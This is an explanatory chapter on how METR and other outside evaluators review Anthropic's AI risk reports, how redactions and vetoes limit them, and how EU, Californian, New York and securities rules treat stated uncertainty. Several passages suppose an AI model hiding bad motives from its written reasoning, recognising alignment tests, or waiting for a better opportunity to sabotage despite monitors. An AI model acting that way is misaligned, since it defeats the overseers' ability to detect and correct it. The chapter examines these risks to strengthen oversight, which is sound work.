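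## Publishing disagreement from outside reviewers

A lab can keep its own staff's objections private, but outside reviewers can publish theirs under their own names, subject to any conditions the lab sets before sharing material with them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least five times since October 2025, and has more than once accepted the company's rating while disputing the argument for it.

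### The pilot review

METR began reviewing the 2025 sabotage pilot on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team the draft report. The team saw both the full text and the version with planned redactions, along with sample data from alignment tests and the company's internal review. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and asked for more detail on five subjects.

The reviewers graded 16 claims on three questions: whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether its reasoning held up, and whether they agreed. They agreed with 14 claims, including the main one, that Claude Opus 4 added very little to catastrophic risk. They "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, but they found significant faults in Anthropic's reasoning for both claims.

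They worried most that training could have taught the model to act on bad motives without mentioning them in its written reasoning, where Anthropic would look for signs of trouble. They thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so it only slightly lowered their confidence in the conclusion.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, an assumption behind one of the main safety claims. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

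To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read them, and got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen them. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and it couldn't publish the answers.

An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Readers get a better report, but they can't see most of what was wrong with the draft. A lab that needs a lot of correction may get as favourable a review as one that got things right the first time.

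### Evidence that arrived after release

METR dealt with this problem differently in its next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to the unredacted report and other materials. Anthropic revised the report after receiving criticism, so METR published one review of the 11 February 2026 version and another of the 3 March version. METR recommended that readers use the first review, which covers the original report.

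METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also thought that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the alignment tests, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested. The reviewers knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

They added that they would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable to consider in March, but the executives who approved the release couldn't have known it, because the evidence could only exist after the model was released.

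A few quiet weeks are also fairly weak evidence about sabotage. Suppose an assessor starts with a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and thinks that such a model would cause a noticeable incident in its first weeks 30% of the time. After a quiet start, the chance that it is misaligned is

(0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98) ≈ 1.4%.

If the model would wait for a better opportunity, the quiet start hardly changes the estimate. The quiet start is better evidence about the model's abilities, because many users try to get a new model to do impressive things and tend to publicise their successes.

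### Accepting "very low" but rejecting the argument

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the section containing this argument using the report, some non-public material and information from an earlier review. In its review, which appeared in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

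Much of METR's criticism concerned Anthropic's survey of 16 technical staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys, since people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

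The sample is too small to rule out substantial disagreement among staff. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer "no" to a question, up to 17% of the whole staff could still think the answer is "yes" (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). METR's survey that spring of how technical staff use AI at work had 349 respondents, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A unanimous "no" from a sample that large would lower the limit to below 1%. But a larger sample would not help if most respondents shared the same misjudgment.

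METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", which only someone with the underlying responses could have noticed. If the other 15 people all answered "no", excluding the blank raises the limit only from 17% to 18%. But people may leave a question blank because they are unsure or don't want to give an unwelcome answer, and counting the blank as a "no" hides this.

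The argument itself also had a gap. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might greatly accelerate research well before then. For example, a model that can't replace even a junior researcher could still let a hundred senior ones do twice as much work. Even a perfect survey about replacing junior staff could therefore miss part of the danger.

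The reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with "very low" based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. They agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't carry out research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

The outside evidence supports the rating for Opus 4.6 but does not fix Anthropic's method. If Anthropic used the same survey to assess its next model, a reassuring result would be no more reliable than before, and the new model would have no public record yet. By the time of the May review, Anthropic had already reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. METR therefore recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that might give earlier warning of rapid progress.

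If METR could only have voted for or against the rating in May, it would have had to vote for it, and the public would have heard that an independent evaluator agreed with Anthropic. A vote against would have suggested that METR thought the risk was higher. Reporting the verdict on the rating separately from the verdict on the assessment avoids both misunderstandings. A regulator who read both would know that the model was probably safe in this respect, but that Anthropic should improve its assessment before relying on it again.

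Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response. In an updated review that covered those changes, METR still didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported the conclusion, and it again recommended the original review to readers.

### Reviewing the August report with more and less access

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report for METR and published their review in October. They had only the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes to their wording and methodology but kept all their conclusions.

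Reviewers in this position can check whether an argument is consistent and whether the cited evidence supports it, but they can't easily discover that a factual claim is wrong. In the pilot, METR learned about the training pressure because it could ask about matters the report left unresolved.

METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research. The review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working on the study at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

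METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress because of AI. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is meant to make a lab act before the danger is serious.

The review also revealed that the public version of Anthropic's report kept the company's conclusion but left out the doubt expressed in the private version, much as the CIA's white paper on Iraq had done. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor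 of 2 overall".

METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If an estimate is centred on 1.97 and is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is a little under half. Anthropic had reason to put the chance lower, but "not yet" suggests that it had ruled the possibility out.

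### How the reviewers stated their own uncertainty

In the larger study, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 than it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny and Brinsa. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| What METR estimated | Central estimate | How it described the uncertainty |
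|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier rate | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Growth in the index for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; between 1.1 and 2.9 with other methods of analysis |
| Growth in the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Two possible explanations for the lower figure |
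| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | A guess, with substantial uncertainty |

METR stated its uncertainty better than Anthropic did in most of its ratings. METR separated statistical error from uncertainty about method. The confidence interval covers only errors in each model's score, so a reader who saw only that interval would be too confident in the estimate. METR also said that most of its team reached the headline conclusion, which implies that at least one person didn't. Listing each team member's estimate would be even more useful.

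In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, as it had the February survey, although this time the answers suggested more danger.

Some of the careful wording disappeared when others summarised it. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, gave the range as "CI ~1.3x-3x" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, turning two values that wouldn't surprise METR into a confidence interval. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

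The October estimates also help explain why METR called it only "plausible" that the July models had crossed the threshold. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is below the threshold. If progress has tripled, the factor is 2.6, well above it. The comparison period matters too, because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace before AI assistance, and its researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. If AI had made them 15% faster by then (an invented figure), the total effect would be about

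1.8 × 1.15 ≈ 2.1,

which is just over the threshold. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who hadn't worked on the study, went further than the organisation did. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the study and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Readers learned about her view because METR's staff can publicly disagree with its published position, which few lab employees can do so easily.

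### What the public couldn't see

Most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the November study is missing from the public version. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR described some of the missing evidence in a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

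Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If the danger is that AI research will speed up beyond human control, publishing details of how one lab sped it up could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped those competitors. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on both safety and competitive grounds.

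METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This is a particular problem because METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. A second team might well reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether progress will keep accelerating. He accepted the redactions as necessary to get the study at all, but thought Congress should subpoena the full version.

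The pilot shows a less drastic way to handle secret material. METR checked whether Anthropic had marked every cut, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. A summary can still tell readers what kind of number was withheld and why it matters. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing material on how its models differed in capability, and Anthropic added details to the public report.

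### Veto, redaction and delay

METR's terms have varied a good deal from one piece of work to another.

| Work | The lab's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose | METR said that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions |
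| Review of the August section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Anthropic used neither |
| Study of Anthropic's research pace, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto is the most dangerous of these powers, because the public may never learn that a lab has used it. Anthropic didn't block the October review, but readers can't tell from published reviews alone how often labs block others. Even an unused veto might lead a reviewer to soften a criticism.

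Redaction can also mislead if the lab chooses what to cut. Suppose a reviewer finds five reassuring facts and five worrying ones, and the lab approves publication of four reassuring facts and one worrying one. The published review could then give a false overall impression even if every sentence in it is true.

METR's main protection is its right to say whether a lab has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. METR routinely includes this statement, so a review without one would be a warning. If a reviewer mentioned redactions only when they seemed serious, readers couldn't tell whether its other reviews involved any.

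The four-company report covered the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would intentionally cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Backlist reproduces METR's explanation that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies had no editorial control over the public one. Private reports let a reviewer criticize each lab bluntly and discuss its confidential information, but the public still depends on the reviewer to include the substance of that criticism in the public report.

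In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR better terms for future work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now work inside the company with access similar to employees', and that Anthropic can't veto their publications. The company can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The November study showed that redactions can remove a great deal from a report even when nobody blocks its publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

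OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Delays matter because labs release new models often. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date it was assessing. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought about as much progress as seven months at the old pace. A lab that could delay a review by another six months might not need a veto, because few people would still care about the model by then. A fixed limit on delays would prevent this, as would letting the reviewer publish its verdict immediately and its evidence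 later.

### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No". He argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. He thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

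He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the evaluators' position look stronger than it is. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the regulator can usually fine the bank or restrict its business. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could do little except tell the public.

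Money is also a concern, though a smaller one. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which labs charge for using a model). METR says several AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Access may matter more to METR than money. An evaluator that depends on access to the labs has a reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody threatens it.

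What METR has published since Gyges wrote in September is a partial answer. In November it said that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold, that the company's public wording was less informative than it could have been, and that most of the best evidence was missing. In May it had already called the company's argument inadequate and reported the miscounted answer. A reviewer that only wanted to please its host would probably have left these criticisms out.

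METR has been much less critical of the overall ratings, though. In its reviews of the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report, and the February and August sections on automated research, it agreed that the risk was low or very low. Those ratings may have been right, but outsiders can't yet tell whether METR would publish a higher rating than Anthropic's if it thought the danger was serious, because it hasn't done so in any of these reviews.

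Replacing METR with people who have no ties to the labs would also risk losing expertise. Anthropic says its evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong. People with that expertise have often worked in the field for years and know many of the same people. Someone with no ties to the labs might have missed the significance of the training pressure in the pilot.

A better remedy might be for several reviewers with different backgrounds to examine the same evidence. OpenAI's four assessors are a step towards this, though METR is one of them and their agreed scopes may not overlap. If two teams examined the same redacted material and published separate verdicts, the public would have some idea of how much the verdict depended on the reviewer. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face makes a related point, reported by EconoTimes, that repeatable tests and evaluators'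 expertise matter as well as access. Lawmakers could also give reviewers powers that no lab can revoke.

Even an independent reviewer would need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's profits against established rules, but a reviewer asked to check that a risk is "low" first has to decide what the word means, and another reviewer might decide differently. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that more people can argue about it and gradually develop such rules for risk.

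## What laws and regulators ask labs to say about uncertainty

The three main texts on frontier risk assessments don't define what a lab must mean by "low risk". Lawmakers could define it, much as accounting rules define what a company must mean by "profit".

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but the law behind it has been enforceable since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
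| Probability of harm | Required, but words are enough | Not required | Not required |
| Confidence in the estimate | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Uncertainties | Required in several places | Not required | Not required |
| Dissent | Outside evaluators' reports only | Not required | Not required |
| Who receives the assessment | The EU's AI Office in full, the public in summary | The public in summary; a state office for risks from internal use | The public in summary; a state office for risks from internal use |

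### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. The code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

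For each risk, signatories to the code must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". They may give a percentage range, but they may also write "probability: unlikely" beside "impact: high", and the code doesn't define "unlikely". Two labs could both comply if one used the word to mean 1–10%, as Anthropic did in its biology figures, and the other used it to mean 20–45%.

Signatories must also decide in advance which risks they will accept, mainly using measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own risk tolerance but can't change it at will just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks but must record how and why.

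The code's rule on safety margins is the closest it comes to requiring a statement of confidence. A lab must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, its assessment and its safeguards. Suppose a lab would consider a model dangerous if it scored 60% on a test of weapons knowledge. With a margin of 10 points, the lab would act at 50%. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, but it mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one factor. A lab that has had to correct an old rating, as Anthropic did in August, therefore has a reason to widen its margin.

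Before releasing a model, the lab must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, the lab must update the report. The requirement to name these conditions could be the most useful one in the code. For example, a lab might write that its conclusion depends on its monitors catching at least 90% of sabotage attempts, and the AI Office could then ask for the latest figure.

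In the Model Report, a lab must explain its uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The lab must also explain the uncertainties in its forecasts of when it will reach the next capability tier. But no rule requires it to list its doubts about the overall risk estimate or rate how well the evidence supports that estimate.

Labs normally give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to keep every statement of doubt in the summary, so the public could miss caveats that the AI Office sees.

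### Dissent under the code

The code gives outside evaluators a stronger position than a lab's own staff. A signatory must have independent evaluators test a new model unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the lab has searched and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the lab must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Any reports from the evaluators go into the Model Report, subject to confidentiality. The lab doesn't have to endorse them, so the AI Office can read a disagreement that the lab rejects.

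When independent evaluators study a model after its release, the lab can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI's published terms for its embedded assessors contain no such fixed limit.

The code requires evaluators to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the lab. It isn't clear whether METR would qualify, since it relies on labs for access and free tokens. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the labs. Such teams would depend on governments for access instead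 of on the labs' goodwill.

"Challenge of decisions" inside the company is only one example in a list of signs of a healthy risk culture. Another is an anonymous survey in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. The lab must tell the AI Office how it decided to go ahead and keep track of its key decisions in case the office asks, but it doesn't have to report who objected or why. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) advises on these duties, but it focuses on who should hold each responsibility and covers risk culture in less depth.

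The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025 (ITPro, *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*).

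The office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Regulators could use such requests to ask what probability a lab meant by "unlikely", even though the code doesn't require a number.

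### California, New York and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires less detail. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It can publish these in a system card. A lab could comply by writing that it assessed four risks, found each one low and used two outside evaluators, without mentioning that one evaluator disagreed.

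The legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it didn't create a standard format or scale. It defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's, so a Californian official who reads that catastrophic risk is "very low" still doesn't know how likely the lab thinks it is that an incident will kill 60 people.

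California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to disclose such assessments to the public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Labs may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as they safely can. An official could use that rule to ask whether a lab had removed factual information or an expression of doubt.

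New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law because lawmakers replaced much of its original text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Labs will send their summaries on internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

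The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) will also let that office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that help safety and transparency. This power could matter more than any of the act's current requirements. The office could probably use it to ask labs for a probability range and a record of disagreements without waiting for a new law, though a lab might challenge such a rule in court.

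Federal policy could override both states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but this one also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. It didn't specify how labs should express uncertainty. A national standard could establish one vocabulary for doing so, or it could replace the state reports with even less detailed ones.

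### Whether the law rewards vague wording

Both state acts ban a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

Imagine a lab whose assessors privately put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1–5%. It has three ways to describe this:

- "Below 0.1%" would be false, and the attorney general could prove it from the assessors' notes.
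- "Between 1% and 5%" would be honest. The lab could defend it even if a catastrophe happened the next month, because the notes would show how the assessors reached it.
- "Low" would be hard to prove false, because neither the lab nor the law has defined it.

A lawyer who wants to avoid both a prosecution and an alarming headline will describe the risk as "low", so the ban works better against precise lies than against vague reassurance. The good-faith exception does make it safer for labs to give honest numerical estimates, which they might otherwise fear could count as false after an accident.

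Another worry, raised in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that labs will avoid talking about catastrophic risk. They can't avoid it entirely, because they have to publish the results of their assessments. But a chief executive might stop giving a personal estimate of the risk in interviews, and the public would lose one of its few sources of numerical estimates from labs' leaders.

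The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California State Assembly. For a company at the act's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Ordinary accident lawsuits create a different problem, because plaintiffs can use a lab's written risk estimates against it. American courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose a lab writes that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million. If a $2 million safeguard would have removed the risk, the estimate is good evidence that the lab should have paid for it. A lab that writes down no estimate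 avoids creating this evidence, but it also has less to show that it took the risk seriously.

### What whistleblower rules add

California's whistleblower rules somewhat encourage accuracy. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are often best placed to notice a misleading summary. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger", or that the lab has broken the act. The rules therefore protect an assessor who reports the word "low" because she has good reason to think it is materially misleading.

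An employee who disagrees with a rating still has no right to publish her view. As with Anthropic's own channel, her disagreement may not count as a breach. Large labs must offer an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who reported each month, and share reports with directors and officers each quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, and New York's act has no equivalent section.

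### What a listed company has to tell investors

A lab that sells shares to the public in the United States must also follow securities law, which prohibits false statements about material facts and omissions that make the lab's other statements misleading. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its size. If a $500 billion company had a 0.1% yearly chance of being destroyed by an accident, the expected loss to shareholders would be $500 million a year, so the company couldn't ignore the risk just because the accident was unlikely.

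The court addressed dissent more directly in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy company. Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. But a company doesn't have to disclose every doubt. In the court's example, it didn't have to mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues.

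By analogy, a lab that told investors "we believe the risk is low" might have to disclose that its main outside reviewer had rejected the argument, but probably not that one of seven assessors had doubts. Seniority is a poor guide to whose doubts matter for safety, though, because a junior assessor may be the only one who has tested the monitor.

Other parts of securities law encourage hedging. Since 1995, companies have had some protection from lawsuits over forecasts if they add "meaningful cautionary statements", except for forecasts made in an initial public offering. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that shareholders can't sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Companies respond with long lists of things that "could" happen, usually without saying how likely they are.

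A lab may therefore give investors and readers of its risk reports opposite impressions. Its lawyers have reason to stress danger in the share prospectus, because a warning helps defend against a lawsuit, while its sales staff would prefer a reassuring risk report. Anthropic's warning to investors and its "low" risk ratings can both be accurate, but a regulator could reasonably ask for the probability behind each.

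### A best estimate or an upper bound

Even if labs gave a regulator numerical risk estimates, the regulator would still have to decide how to compare them with a legal limit. It could require a lab's best estimate of the risk to be below the limit, or require the lab to show that the risk is very unlikely to exceed it.

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people. Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, each want to release a model. Alder has done little testing and is very unsure of its risk estimate, while Birch has tested its model thoroughly.

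| Estimate of yearly risk | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Median (as likely to be too high as too low) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Mean | about 1 in 3,800 | about 1 in 14,700 |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

Both models pass if the regulator uses the median, and Alder's looks safer. If the regulator uses the 95% upper bound instead, Birch's still passes but Alder's fails by a factor of ten.

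The mean also puts Alder over the limit, so the phrase "best estimate" isn't precise enough for a law. The means in the table assume that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For Alder, the upper bound is 20 times the median, so

σ = ln(20) / 1.645 ≈ 1.82,

and the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about 5.25. Alder could truthfully call 1 in 20,000 its best estimate, although its average risk is more than five times higher.

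The choice of rule also affects how much a lab tests. Alder already passes under the median rule, so it has no reason to investigate further and risk discovering something bad. Under the upper-bound rule, it has to reduce its uncertainty before it can release the model, and another round of testing might be enough.

The US nuclear regulator has combined realistic and cautious estimates since 1988. A plant owner can calculate realistically how hot the fuel would get in a cooling accident, but must also account for the uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the temperature would stay within the limit. In its guidance, the regulator accepts a probability of 95%. This gives engineers a realistic figure for running the plant as well as the cautious one used for the legal decision.

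Nuclear engineers can heat fuel rods in a laboratory, but nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe. An upper bound on the total risk from AI would therefore rest largely on judgment, and a strict limit might lead labs to state implausibly narrow ranges. A regulator could begin by requiring upper bounds on quantities that labs can test, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitor misses.

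### Proposals for a common standard

Regulators can't easily compare labs that report in different formats. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds this problem in biological risk assessments, where labs also use different test methods and points of comparison. It makes nine recommendations, partly to make the assessments easier to compare.

Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices behind a safety claim, including what the lab means by "safe", what it counts as a conclusive evaluation and when it decides to stop testing. Labs would have to disclose these choices but could still make them freely. That would be easier to agree on than a single method, and readers could at least see when two labs using the word "low" had applied different tests.

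The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that can't compel labs to do anything, has helped develop templates and sketches for safety cases, including one for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious cyber harm. These give labs a common way to structure an argument but no common scale for expressing confidence in its conclusion.

Standards bodies have already written some of the missing definitions, though for other purposes. In ISO/IEC 15026, the international standard for assurance cases, a claim sets limits on the value of a property and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "Catastrophic risk is low" meets almost none of these requirements. In its voluntary AI risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also recommends that developers report measures of uncertainty with their test results.

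A regulator could combine such a definition with a probability table like the one in Directive 203 and add bands for chances below 1%. The AI Office could recommend this in guidance, since signatories have agreed to interpret the code in line with the office's guidance on the AI Act.

### The Nimrod objection

Critics of a fixed scale expect labs to fill in the boxes without thinking. The best evidence for this is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which the manufacturer BAE Systems completed for the Ministry of Defence in 2005. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died.

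The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the accident and reported in 2009 that the safety case had been a "tick-box" exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. BAE Systems had presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards still open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without examining it properly.

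The assessors rated a fuel leak "improbable", which was defined to mean that it would happen to only one or two aircraft in the fleet's lifetime. The military's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. The clear definition didn't prevent the error, because nobody compared the rating with the maintenance records.

The Nimrod case shows that a standard form can give false comfort, and an AI lab with a tight release schedule could easily fill one in just as carelessly. But leaving the terms undefined wouldn't have made BAE's engineers investigate more thoroughly. The definition at least let investigators show that the rating was wrong, which would have been harder if the safety case had called the risk "very low but not negligible". Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, not abandoned, and suggested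 calling them "risk cases" so that authors wouldn't start by assuming safety.

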